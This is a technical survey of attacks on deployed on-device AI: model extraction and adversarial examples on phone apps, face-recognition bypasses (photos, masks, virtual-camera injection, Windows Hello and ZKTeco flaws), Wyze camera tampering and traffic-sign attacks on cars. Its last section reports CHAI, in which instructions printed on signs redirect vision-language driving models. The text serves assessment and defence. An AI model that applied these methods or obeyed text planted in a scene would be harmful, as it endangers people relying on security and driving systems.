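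The paper's headline result is a rise in the attack's success rate from 10.23 to 89.03 per cent, with changes a hundred times smaller. That result comes from a single model, a general object recogniser, which was by far the easiest to fool. With changes of the same tiny size, the skin-cancer classifier was fooled in 1.9 per cent of cases and the sign-language classifier in 0.6 per cent.

These changes may also be too small for a camera to pick up. Zhou and colleagues measure a change by its ℓ₂ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, their largest distance, 1.0, averages about two-thirds of one brightness step when spread over a 224 × 224 colour picture. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file could round much of that away.

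An attacker who has the model's gradients still needs to know how the app prepares its input, because a change computed for wrongly scaled pictures is useless. Huang and colleagues say that TIM, a later tool by Wu and colleagues, recovers the app's code for preparing inputs and reading outputs, and rebuilds the model with the operation settings that the mobile format had dropped.

### Results on real apps

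Some attackers don't need gradients from the original model, because developers often take a public model, replace its last layer and train the result on their own pictures. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, prepared adversarial examples on public models that closely resembled those in the apps, and their attacks succeeded against all ten apps they tried.

Smart App Attack refines the method by comparing the app's model with public ones layer by layer, treating a structural match of at least 80 per cent as a sign of common origin. Matching weights then show which layers the developer did not change. The attacker retrains the same public model in the same way, but with only two classes, such as "stop sign" and the sign that the app most often mistakes for it. In a laboratory test on stop signs, adversarial examples made with this surrogate worked in 78 per cent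 of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the 2021 method.

Huang and Chen searched 63,112 apps, found 53 with models derived from public ones, and successfully attacked 38 of them (71.7 per cent). They counted an attack as successful if altered pictures of a chosen class fooled the app and people could not see the alteration, but they set no minimum share of pictures that had to work. In the three apps they describe in detail, the attack worked on 47 of 50 skin cancer pictures, 38 of 50 traffic sign pictures and 28 of 50 banknote pictures. Some attacks failed because the attackers lacked a list of the model's labels or enough pictures of a rare disease, so those failures are little evidence that the models are robust.

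Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) used a stricter test in *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*. They collected 245 distinct models from 62,583 apps and counted a model as defeated only if an attack method produced working adversarial examples for 80 per cent of the sample pictures. By that rule, the attacks on the traffic-sign and banknote apps would have counted as failures.

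Existing attack methods defeated 16 of the 245 models, or 6.53 per cent, without adaptation. The team then used its own tool, AdvDroid, to work out what input each model required, extract encrypted models from memory, and query those it could not load. This raised the number of defeated models to 116, or 47.35 per cent. Of the 100 additional models, 80 required only that the input be prepared correctly, for example by scaling the pixels properly, and a patient attacker can find the information about the app needed to do this.

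The figure of 47.35 per cent probably understates what is possible today. Deng and colleagues attacked only image models, but the 245 models in their total seem to include some for sound and text, which would count as undefeated. More than half of the models were in TensorFlow Lite, and the team believed that nobody could convert those back to a form with gradients. REOM has since done so. However, the team's criteria were generous, because they counted a model as defeated if any one of nine methods worked and accepted any wrong answer.

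They also found that attacks succeeded 5 to 10 percentage points less often on quantised models than on the same models at full precision. They attribute this to gradient masking, in which rounding hides the slopes an attacker follows but leaves the underlying weakness in place. Counting that difference as protection would be unwise.

### The same model in every unit

An adversarial example prepared on one model may not work on another, as the wide range for Zhou's surrogates shows. This uncertainty largely disappears if both devices run the same model. An input x′ for which f(x′; θ) is wrong on the attacker's unit gives the same wrong answer on every other unit, apart from small differences in how their chips round numbers. Zhang and colleagues call this a cross-node attack. They point out that the attacker also learns about any defence built into the model, since his copy includes it.

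They tested how common defences hold up when an attacker prepares examples on one device and uses them on others:

| Defence | Share of attacks that failed on the other devices |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training: training on adversarial examples with correct labels | 0% |
| Random variation inside the network during inference | At most 5.19%, and 0.78% if the attacker gets ten tries |
| Retraining a separate model for each device | 44.29% for small changes, 29.83% for large ones |
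| VeilNN, their own method | 56.92% for small changes, 35.29% for large ones |

The zero for adversarial training was inevitable if the researchers counted only examples that had already worked on the attacker's device, because an identical model would fail on all of them. Adversarial training can still make such examples harder to find. When Deng and colleagues applied it to 20 models from real apps, an average of 37.5 per cent of adversarial examples stopped working. However, once an attacker has found one that works, the training does not protect other devices running the same model.

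VeilNN gives each user a different version of the model. To disguise the network's structure, it adds neurons whose contributions cancel out, splits some layers, merges others, and inserts pairs of layers that together leave the data unchanged. These changes alone would not affect the model's answers, so an adversarial example that fools one version would still fool the others. VeilNN therefore also shifts the weights by different random amounts in each version, which moves the boundaries between answers. An adversarial example that just crosses a boundary in one version may then fall short of it in another.

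At the recommended strengths, VeilNN stopped an average of 49.19 per cent of attacks across five attack methods, and accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by about 3.3 per cent. At the upper end of the recommended range, an adversarial example prepared on one version of the model fooled another 45.51 per cent of the time. If five examples succeeded independently at that rate, at least one would work 95 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who can try repeatedly will still gain a good deal.

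An attacker who has the original model, from which all the versions derive, does much better and succeeds 80.03 per cent of the time. This is a problem for a maker who adopts VeilNN in an update, because every unit sold before then contained the original. An attacker might also buy several units and look for one example that fools all their versions. Such an example would probably be more likely to fool other units too. The evidence comes from standard academic image datasets and doesn't yet show how well VeilNN would work in a product. The maker would also have to keep a separate reference hash for every unit to detect tampering.

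### Getting the input to the victim

All these results assume that the altered input reaches the victim's model. Huang and colleagues consider delivering that input the main unsolved problem for such attacks on phones, where the user normally controls the input and the app transforms it before passing it to the model.

This objection is strong for the skin-cancer app, where a copied model adds almost no danger for a patient who photographs their own skin and wants a correct answer. Huang and Chen made the app report melanoma as healthy skin, but an attacker doesn't have the patient's photograph, so he can't compute a change for it in advance. He could look for a universal pattern that fools the model on most pictures, but he would still have to insert it between the camera and the model. Anyone with that much control over the phone could change the diagnosis on the screen instead.

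The objection holds only for products where the user supplies the input and wants the right answer, and nobody else can influence what the sensor picks up.

| Product | Who controls the input | What a copied model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-cancer or plant-disease app | The user, who wants a correct answer | Very little |
| Filter for received pictures | The sender | Rehearsal until a picture gets through |
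| Banknote reader for blind people | Whoever hands over the note | A way to design a doctored note |
| Door unit, security camera or car | Anyone in view of the lens | Rehearsal, if the effect survives distance, angle and light |
| Identity check on a customer's phone | The customer, who may be cheating | Rehearsal with no failed attempts on record |

Filters for received pictures are probably the clearest exception. Deng and colleagues found one model for detecting explicit images in 19 social and video apps, and altered a picture of a dog so that the model classed it as explicit. An attacker would instead alter an explicit picture so that the filter on the recipient's phone classed it as harmless. The picture arrives as a file, so the alteration doesn't have to survive being captured by a camera, although a messaging service that recompresses pictures may ruin it.

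Strangers can attack a device by putting an image in front of its camera in a public place, but with less precision. Deng and colleagues also attacked a dash-cam app that recognises traffic lights. They could not load its model outside the app, so they trained a surrogate on 50,000 of its outputs. Eight of the ten adversarial images they prepared on the surrogate had the intended effect on the original model. They suggest that an attacker could mount such an image on the car in front, but their test used image files, and a printed sign on a moving car would be much harder to make work.

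An assessor who finds that a model can be copied should therefore record who supplies its input and in what form. If the user is the only source, as with the skin-cancer app, the maker has more reason to worry about competitors than about attacks on other devices.

### Reuse and clues to the training data

A competitor who steals a model for their own use doesn't need access to a victim's device, so the objection about inputs doesn't apply. Deng and colleagues describe AppLock, an app with about a million downloads that contains a face-liveness model from the company Sensory. The model is in a closed format, but nothing in the app checks whether the caller has a licence. An attacker could copy the model and its software library and build another app around them without understanding either. Licence checks did stop the researchers from querying the models in 35 other apps, for which they had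 no valid licence or token.

Restoring gradients also makes a stolen model more useful to a competitor, who can train the PyTorch version further instead of only running inference for its original task. The competitor could, for example, adapt a stolen face detector to its own camera with far fewer pictures than the original developer needed.

The same gradients can help an attacker learn about a model's training data. In model inversion, he adjusts an arbitrary picture x to bring the model's output close to a chosen output t, by minimising ‖f(x; θ) − t‖². Zhou and colleagues mention this use of REOM's converted models but test only adversarial examples. In membership inference, which is simpler, the attacker computes the error L for a record he already has, and an unusually low error suggests that the model was trained on it. How much either method reveals depends on how closely the model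 has memorised its training examples.

For the door unit, inversion threatens the residents more than the people in the training pictures. A thief who has both the model and a resident's stored template can use the template as t and search for a face picture that produces it. Many different pictures can give nearly the same template, so the unit may accept the result even if it doesn't look much like the resident. Even so, the maker should not describe stolen templates as meaningless numbers if the model that produced them can be read from the firmware.

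## Face recognition and cameras: where they are broken

A face-recognition system can admit the wrong person even when its neural network works as the developer intended. In several of the best-documented cases, attackers gave the network a genuine picture of the right person through the wrong channel, or changed how the surrounding software used the network's output.

### From the picture to the lock

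After the door unit finds a face in the camera image, it runs a liveness check. The check may look for signs that the face is on paper or a screen, require the person to nod or blink, or use a sensor to measure depth or heat.

The recognition network then turns the face into its list of numbers, called an embedding. The developer has trained this network to give two pictures of the same person similar lists. A common measure of similarity between a new embedding a and a stored template b is

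s = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Suppose the network produced only two numbers per face, and the resident's template was (0.6, 0.8). A new picture of her might give (0.8, 0.6), for a similarity of 0.96, and a stranger's might give (1, 0), for a similarity of 0.60. With a threshold of 0.70, the unit opens for her and stays shut for the stranger.

| Step | What an attack changes | What the attacker needs |
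|---|---|---|
| Capture | The scene in front of the lens, or the source of the picture | A false face and a place to show it, or a false camera that the system accepts |
| Detection | Whether the software finds a face or person at all | Something to wear or hold up, or write access to the detector's settings |
| Liveness check | The evidence of life, the actions required or the pass mark | A good mask or video, or control of the device that runs the check |
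| Embedding | The numbers that describe the face | A specially prepared picture, or an altered model |
| Comparison | The stored templates or the threshold | Write access to the database or settings |
| Unlock | The "match" message or the signal to the lock | Control of the software that reports the result, or access to the wiring |

An attacker can hold a fake face up to the camera (a presentation attack) or feed the software fake images in place of the camera's (an injection attack). He can also replace the stored template, so that the system matches an unaltered picture to a different person. To forge a result, he skips the comparison and reports a match to the lock or to a bank's server. None of the cases below required the gradient-based attacks that a copied model makes possible.

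### One stranger and 1,000 templates

A face-recognition system also makes mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Its false-match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that it wrongly accepts. At a rate of 1 in 50,000, a phone that stores only its owner's face will accept one random stranger in 50,000. A door terminal with 1,000 enrolled people compares the stranger with all of them, and one false match is enough to open the door. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of that is

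1 − (1 − 1/50,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0198

or about 2 per cent. If 35 strangers each tried once, the chance that at least one got in would be about 50 per cent. In a building with 40 enrolled residents, a single stranger's chance would be only 0.08 per cent.

To match the phone's level, the large terminal would need a false-match rate of about 1 in 50 million. Raising the threshold lowers the rate, but the terminal then turns away more of the people it should admit. Alternatively, people can show a card or enter a number first, so that the terminal compares each face with a single template. The independence assumption is rough, because a stranger who resembles one enrolled person may also resemble that person's brother.

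The false-match rate measures how often the system wrongly matches strangers who make no effort to deceive it. It does not cover someone who holds up a photograph of a resident, because the network correctly matches the face in the photograph to hers.

### Phones and printed photographs

The British consumer organisation Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022 and unlocked 133 of them (64 per cent) with a printed photograph of the owner. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* gives failure rates of 53 per cent for 2023, 72 per cent for 2024 and 63 per cent for 2025. The attacker needs the victim's phone and a suitable photograph, but no technical skill.

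The Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond published newer test results in July 2026. According to TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026), a photograph unlocked 92 (69 per cent) of the 133 phones that Consumentenbond had tested since June 2023 and that were still on sale. The figure three years earlier was 43 per cent. In tests reported in January 2019, it was 38 per cent (42 of 110 phones), according to Biometric Update's *More than a third of smartphone facial biometric systems defeated with photo*.

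These figures show that the weakness is common and that paying more does not reliably avoid it. The Samsung S25 Ultra, at €1,250, failed the Dutch test. The figures do not prove that face unlock has become worse, because the mix of phones tested may have changed. Motorola, Oppo and Redmi account for 53 of the 92 recent failures, and a maker that sells many similar models can fail many times with the same software.

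Most of the failing phones take a flat picture with an ordinary camera. Apple's Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots onto the face to measure its depth, which a sheet of paper cannot imitate. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 also use a flat picture but passed, so the lack of a depth sensor doesn't fully explain the failures. Speight attributes the Pixels' success to better machine learning. On the phones that failed, then, the network that recognises the owner worked, but the liveness check was too weak or missing.

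Most makers responded by pointing to limits on what face unlock can do. Fairphone told Which? that Android already stops financial apps from using its face unlock, and said it was reviewing its warnings. Honor and Motorola called the feature a convenience, and Motorola added that its phones require a code after a restart or four idle hours. OnePlus cited a notice that users must read before switching the feature on. None of these makers promised a fix for phones already sold. Samsung's newer S26 series passed the British test, which the S25 series had failed. Owners of an affected phone can switch face unlock off and use a fingerprint or a PIN. Otherwise a thief with a photograph of the owner can read their messages and email, even if the banking app stays locked.

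### Masks

A phone that rejects photographs may still accept a mask. *UiAs* (2026), a paper on detecting masks with wireless signals, tested three phones or tablets from each of four large manufacturers. One participant enrolled their face, and another wore a detailed mask that copied its features and shape. The devices accepted the mask in 64.17 per cent of attempts on average but rejected flat pictures.

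With 30 attempts on each of the 12 devices, that average corresponds to 231 of 360 attempts. The most resistant device accepted the mask 11 times out of 30. If it allowed five independent tries, the mask would get through at least once about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers did not name the devices, so buyers cannot use the result to choose a phone. They also had help from the people whose faces they copied, which a thief would not have.

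A cheaper kind of mask is a victim's face printed on stretchable nylon cloth. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) presents a set of test pictures of attackers wearing these masks. The cloth takes the shape of the wearer's head, so the mask has depth but doesn't match the shape of the victim's face.

An attacker may also use a presentation attack to avoid recognition. Europol's definition, quoted in ASIS International's *Bypassing Biometric Screening*, covers both impersonating an enrolled person and hiding one's own identity. The second aim matters more for a security camera than for a door.

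Some attacks disrupt image capture without using a false face. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) studies one that uses electromagnetic interference. The researchers consider it outside the ISO definition of a presentation attack. In their tests, a camera recaptured stored face pictures from a laptop screen. Other laboratories can easily repeat this setup, but it gives only indirect evidence of how the attack would work on people standing at a door.

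### A false camera for Windows Hello

Windows Hello is Microsoft's system for signing in to a computer with a face, fingerprint or PIN. In 2021, Omer Tsarfati of the security company CyberArk showed that it would accept pictures from a fake camera. His team built a USB device that identified itself as a compatible camera and sent the computer infrared pictures of the victim.

*Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* (Tsarfati, 2023) explains that a USB device describes itself to the computer, which has no standard way to check the description. Windows Hello cameras send both a colour and an infrared picture, but the paper found that sign-in depended only on the infrared one and worked even while the colour channel showed a cartoon character.

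The network had again recognised the right face, and Tsarfati locates the fault in the decision to trust pictures from external devices. He compares a camera with a keyboard. An attacker with a fake keyboard still needs the password, but one with a fake camera needs only a picture of the victim's face, which is on show in public every day. An infrared picture is harder to get than an ordinary one, but an attacker could take it by passing close to the victim with a suitable camera. The attacker also needs physical access to the victim's computer. CyberArk had no evidence that anybody had used the attack.

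Microsoft released a fix in July 2021 that restricts Windows Hello to trusted cameras. According to Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021), existing users had to confirm their identity once with a PIN, and an optional setting blocks all external cameras for face sign-in. Enhanced Sign-in Security, a mode that requires special hardware and firmware from the computer's manufacturer, also stops the attack when switched on. Threatpost (2021) reported from Tsarfati's conference talk that bypasses were still possible in some scenarios after the patch.

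### Tax fraud through a virtual camera

Criminals in China used injection for profit. The case appears in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE. Prompt Risk DB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, says the attackers bought identity details and high-quality face photographs on a black market, then opened accounts in the victims' names in a government tax system. They turned the photographs into videos with effects such as blinking and fed these to the identity check through modified phones and a virtual camera, which is software that the phone treats as a real camera. Once verified, they issued fake invoices.

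According to AVID (2023), another database of AI failures, two people began the scheme in 2018 and used the Shanghai tax system. Accounts differ on the money involved. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* puts the value of the fake invoices at US$76.2 million. MITRE (2023) reports losses of more than $77 million, while AVID reports that the pair collected $77 million. The newspaper's description is the safest, because the value of an invoice is not necessarily what its forger earned or what the state lost.

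The liveness check failed because it accepted an animated photograph as a living person. But the system also relied on a phone that belonged to the attacker. A better liveness model would have forced him to make a better video, but he could still have submitted it from that phone. The ATLAS entry records no response from the tax authority.

### Evidence on injection since then

In December 2025, ATLAS added another case, in which attackers combine face-swapping tools with a virtual camera to pass a bank's identity check. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the case came from the internal attack team of iProov, a company that sells face verification. The team's attack succeeded in a test environment and had no real victims.

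An injection attack takes somewhat more preparation than holding up a photograph but is easier to repeat on a large scale, as Allgrove said in a February 2026 talk for the test laboratory Ingenium, covered in Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*. A person has to wear a mask for each attempt, whereas software can send the same kind of video to thousands of accounts. Allgrove also noted that false data can enter before the app, inside it or after it.

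Official bodies take injection attacks seriously. BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, and the European Association for Biometrics were examining them in 2021. By July 2026 a new standard was in preparation, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. The evidence on how often these attacks happen is much weaker. iProov (2026) claims that injection attacks on Apple's iOS grew by 740 per cent in 2025, but the company sells protection against them, and without a starting number the growth rate doesn't show how common they are.

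One defence is to check whether the video comes from a virtual camera. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes a detector that does this without using visual cues from the video, and recommends using it alongside the liveness check. The extra check makes sense because an injected video can be a flawless recording of a real person. It helps less against an attacker who fully controls the phone and can also alter the information the detector collects.

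### Match results forged on the phone

Many app developers buy face recognition as a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code from a specialist supplier. *The Living Dead* (Wang, Luo and Lau, 2023) examined 18 face SDKs for Android and found insecure design or implementation in 11. It also scanned apps on the market and found that financial apps were the main users of face SDKs, and that most of these financial apps included insecure ones.

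In the most popular arrangement, the phone checks liveness and a server then compares the face with an identity photograph. The phone sends the server one to three pictures instead of a whole video, which saves data and avoids a long wait for users with a poor connection. But the server then has to rely on a liveness result from a phone that may belong to the attacker.

Some SDKs set the required movements or the passing score on the phone. An attacker who changed these settings could reduce the interactive check to a check of one still picture, or remove it. Other SDKs sent the liveness result and the picture from the phone without securely linking them, so an attacker could pair a passing result with someone else's photograph. Encrypting the message did not prevent this if the attacker could swap the picture before encryption.

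None of these cases required an attack on a neural network. The server should choose the movements and the pass mark, and one cryptographic check should cover both the result and the picture, so that it fails if either changes. Sending the whole video to the server for analysis gives more protection, because the phone then produces no liveness result for an attacker to forge. An attacker with full control of the phone can still inject a video, as the tax fraudsters did.

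Wang and colleagues blame both the suppliers, who leave insecure options in their SDKs, and the companies that choose those options when they build the SDKs into apps. In one of their cases, the supplier's SDK returned an encrypted result meant for the supplier to verify, but a library that helped financial apps use the SDK did not handle the result securely. An assessor should therefore test the finished app even if the SDK has passed its own test.

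### Replaced templates in Windows Hello

In 2025, Baptiste David and Tillmann Osswald of the German security company ERNW attacked the business version of Windows Hello by changing its stored templates. The attack, described in Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), requires administrator rights on the computer. BSI funded most of the work.

Windows encrypts the template database, but the computer stores everything needed to derive the key, so an administrator can decrypt the database and alter it. Windows also stores a hash of the database to detect changes, but an administrator can replace the hash along with the data. In their first demonstration, the researchers swapped the identities attached to two enrolled faces, so that each person's face opened the other's account.

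The attack lets a local administrator act as another user without knowing that user's PIN or password. The administrator already controls the computer, but the other user's account may belong to a company domain and give access to email, files and servers elsewhere on the network.

At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, one of the researchers enrolled his face on a separate laptop, extracted the template and planted it on a colleague's computer, which then accepted him as the colleague. TechSpot's *New Faceplant attack exposes serious flaw in Windows Hello at Black Hat* reports that Microsoft confirmed the vulnerability but stressed that exploiting it requires certain conditions. Enhanced Sign-in Security mitigates the attack, but Petri's *Critical Vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business Could Allow Unauthorized Device Access* notes that not all devices support it.

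A more accurate face model would not prevent this attack, since the model correctly matches the face to the template it finds. The weakness is that Windows Hello uses the face only to decide whether to release a key that the computer already holds. With a password, the computer can derive the encryption key from what the user types, so the data stays unreadable until then. The researchers considered protecting the templates with the TPM, a security chip in most modern computers, but concluded that this would add little, because Windows has to read the templates before the user has supplied any secret. They thought the only real solution would be to derive the secret from the face itself, which would mean rebuilding much of the system.

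### The ZKTeco door terminal

The closest real counterpart to the door unit in the running example is a terminal made by ZKTeco, which accepts faces, passwords, electronic passes and QR codes. Other companies sell the same hardware under their own names. Kaspersky, a security company, took apart a new terminal and found 24 vulnerabilities, which it published in June 2024. Securelist's *QR code SQL injection and other vulnerabilities in a popular biometric terminal* divides them by type:

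| Type of flaw | Number | What it can allow |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked text in a database query (SQL injection) | 6 | Passing as another user, reading stored data |
| Writing beyond reserved memory (buffer overflow) | 7 | Running the attacker's code |
| Unchecked text in a system command | 5 | Full control of the terminal |
| Writing files without restriction | 4 | Adding a face, replacing programs |
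| Reading files without restriction | 2 | Copying photographs and password data |

These flaws were all outside the face-recognition model. The easiest to reach was in the QR-code reader, since an attacker only had to stand at the terminal. When shown a malicious code, the terminal identified the visitor as the most recently authorised user without checking his face. Most of the other flaws required access to the terminal's network. The service that accepted commands over that network had no password by default, and the programs behind it ran with the highest privileges, so a mistake in one of them could expose the entire device.

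Kaspersky also described an attack that combines ordinary software flaws with a weak liveness check. An intruder with access to the database can download an authorised user's photograph, print it and show it to the camera. This works only if the terminal's heat detection is off. Anyone who can write to the database can more simply enrol his own face.

The memory chip stored the firmware unencrypted. The maker encrypted its update files, but the key depended on information in the file itself, and the researchers found the decryption code in a public repository. Being able to read the firmware makes the other flaws easier to find, though it does not by itself give an attacker access.

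Kaspersky (2024) reported its findings to ZKTeco before publishing them, but did not know at the time whether ZKTeco had issued patches. It advised owners to put the terminals on a separate network, replace default passwords, switch on heat detection, update the firmware and use QR codes as little as possible. Owners who bought the terminal under another brand may not know that this advice applies to them. GCVE's *CVE-2023-3942* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists two Smartec models alongside ZKTeco's ProFace X and warns that others may be affected.

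### The Wyze security camera

Wyze sells inexpensive home security cameras that run person detection on the device. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer studied the V3, V3 Pro and V4 cameras and presented the work at the DEF CON conference in 2024. They targeted a model that recognises people, vehicles, pets, packages and faces, and helps decide when the owner receives an alert.

Wyze publishes firmware on its website, and earlier hobby projects had shown how to get root access to an older version of the V3. On the running camera, the researchers found a folder of ten files that was missing from the published firmware. The camera had downloaded them from Wyze's servers. A request with the camera's product model and firmware version, both public, was enough to get the corresponding files for the V3 and the V3 Pro.

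Two of the files were readable text listing the five categories and the confidence thresholds for each. The model was a large block of data inside a program library, so a search for ordinary model files would have missed it. The model used a format belonging to the chip supplier Ingenic. The researchers wrote a small program to read the file's header and layers, and learned that the model took colour pictures of 448 by 256 pixels. They also found a public collection of Ingenic's software, including tools for converting models into its formats.

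The V3 Pro's memory chip held six more model files, whose names suggested they were related to faces, vehicles and number plates. Nothing in the camera's software referred to them, and the camera worked normally after the researchers deleted them. Checking whether a product uses a model can keep an assessor from reporting the loss of one that it doesn't use.

The newer cameras ran the model on an accelerator that the researchers could not simulate on a computer. They first wrote their own program to run the model on the camera, but the program drew boxes in the wrong places. They then sent pictures to the camera's own detection program and read the confidence scores from its diagnostic output. The camera alerted the owner to a person only when the score exceeded 0.5, and a face without a body was not enough to trigger an alert.

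With root access, the researchers could change the result without knowing anything about the network. They raised the thresholds in the text files, which suppressed detections, and then changed the labels so that the camera reported a person as a package. Neither edit changed the network's calculation. An owner would still receive alerts and might never suspect that the camera had stopped reporting people.

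The researchers also tried to fool the network by holding printed pictures up to the camera. To choose the pictures, they digitally placed images of other objects over a person and printed the ones that lowered the score most.

| Picture held in front of the person | Person score with the picture | Person score with the picture masked out | Score for the other object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | No detection | 0.82 | Vehicle, 0.87 |
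| Dog | 0.45 | 0.81 | Pet, 0.74 |

The model still found the person easily in the masked versions, which cover the same part of the person as the car and the dog do. So the car and the dog lowered the score through what they showed, not just by hiding the body. In both examples the network itself failed, and the camera would not have reported a person.

However, small changes in distance or angle altered the outcome, and HiddenLayer concluded that the printed pictures were not practical for a real attack. A burglar would also have to hold the picture correctly throughout the approach, and might still trigger a vehicle alert. Editing the text files works every time, but requires control of the victim's camera.

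The researchers got that control because the V3 Pro failed to check text entered during network setup, which let them run commands as root. Wyze patched the flaw in January 2024, before they could report it. The V4, released two months later, had the same flaw. HiddenLayer reported it as CVE-2024-37066, and Wyze fixed it in a later firmware version. Anyone assessing a new camera should therefore repeat the tests that its predecessor failed, even if the maker has fixed the older product.

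## Vehicles: road scene, onboard computer and control signals

A car's driver-assistance system has much the same parts as a security camera that detects people, but the system's output reaches the steering and brakes. An attacker can put something in front of the car's cameras, break into the computer that runs its models, or interfere with the signals that determine which functions the car may use.

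### How the parts connect

Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues describe the layout of recent Teslas in *Glitching AP4*. Cameras send pictures to the driving computer, which Tesla calls Autopilot. It runs the neural networks and works out how the car should move. Its commands reach the steering and braking units over the CAN bus, the network a car's control units use to exchange messages. An Ethernet link connects Autopilot to the infotainment computer, which runs the touchscreen, and to a small controller called the gateway.

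The gateway stores the car's configuration. *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023) lists some of the settings, including the car's region, battery capacity and level of driver assistance. A car can therefore contain a complete driving model that its settings prevent it from using.

### Altered signs and production cars

An attacker can change the road scene without access to the car. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab showed that small stickers on the road surface could make a Tesla's Autopilot misjudge its lane. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. Neither result shows how other makes of car would respond to these attacks.

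Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, compared four production cars from a published list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car gave which result. They recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from recognition software, and designed the stickers on two public models because they had no access to the cars' own.

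One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which gave 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign. The researchers tried each combination three times. Only two combinations worked, and both worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent reported in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar models.

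Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car, which still recognised the altered speed-limit signs. One used an attack that had worked on unfamiliar models only 18.9 per cent of the time in its original paper. The published rates therefore predicted the results poorly, with some too high and others too low.

The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure, with cars starting about 50 metres from the sign and driving at 5 miles an hour. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover that distance, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles an hour. The cars had more time to recognise each sign than they would on most roads, so the attacks might work better in traffic.

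Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted the sales of all five brands, including the one they did not test, and assumed that one model represents its whole brand.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Cars may resist these attacks partly because they keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking usually drops a hidden object within three seconds.

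Suppose a car has n separate chances to recognise a sign, and an attack fools the model with probability p each time. To hide a real sign from a car with such a memory, the attack has to work every time, so its chance of success is

pⁿ

A fake sign has to work only once, so its chance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has 20 independent chances to detect a sign as the car approaches, a sticker that works on each chance 90 per cent of the time hides the sign throughout only about 12 per cent of approaches. A fake sign that works on each chance 10 per cent of the time is accepted at least once in about 88 per cent of approaches. Real chances are not independent, because a sticker that works at 20 metres will probably work at 19 as well, but faking a sign still has an advantage over hiding one.

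When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from roughly 50–90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less. This happened even when the attacker had white-box access, so having a copy of the driving model would not necessarily make such an attack work.

Sign memory does not explain all the failed attacks on the four cars, though. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the one car that the attacks fooled has it. Most of the stickers probably never fooled the cars' models.

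*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a text-to-image model to prepare physical attacks on sign recognition. The harm from a false or missed sign depends on the car, because some cars only display signs to the driver, while others adjust their driving in response.

### Printed instructions

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Some experimental driving systems give such a model images of the road scene, prompt it for an action, and turn its answer into a driving command. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz et al., 2025) tested whether words on a sign could change that answer.

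The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or access to the vehicle, but the researchers assume the attacker can query the model in advance and knows its developer's instructions. A second language model proposes short commands. A search then tries them in different colours and keeps the combinations that most often produce the answer the attacker wants.

The best-known result, a success rate of 81.8 per cent, comes from tests with DriveLM, a method that asks a model a series of questions about pictures from six cameras. The researchers added signs digitally to street photographs from a public dataset and did not use a moving car. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the command they wanted, such as proceeding when it should have stopped for pedestrians. They put DriveLM's questions to the general-purpose models GPT-4o and InternVL instead of a model trained for driving.

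The 81.8 per cent applies to GPT-4o. On photographs not used to design the signs, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 81.9 per cent of the time with a sign and 2.1 per cent without one. For InternVL, the rates were 51.3 and 33.1 per cent, so the signs added only about 18 percentage points.

The wording of the sign mattered more than its appearance. When the aim was to make the car proceed, well-chosen words on a plain sign worked on GPT-4o in 66.2 per cent of cases, and adjusting the colours raised this to 84.2 per cent. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders might not understand the instructions to the car.

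The researchers then printed signs and tested them on a small robot car in a hallway, with a second robot blocking the way. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 87.8 per cent of cases when the sign was on the obstacle and 92.5 per cent when it was to one side. Without a sign, the model gave the wrong command in 4.3 per cent of cases. In one example, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned a possible collision but interpreted the sign as meaning that it was safe to move forward.

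*Beyond Crash* (2026) studies a more ambitious attack, which leads a self-driving car to a destination the attacker chooses. Its physical tests also used a hobby-scale car indoors.

| Work | What the researchers attacked | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen Security Lab, 2019 | Production Tesla | Stickers on the road | Autopilot misjudged its lane |
| *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* | Commercial car's sign recognition | Altered speed-limit signs in real driving | Fooled consistently |
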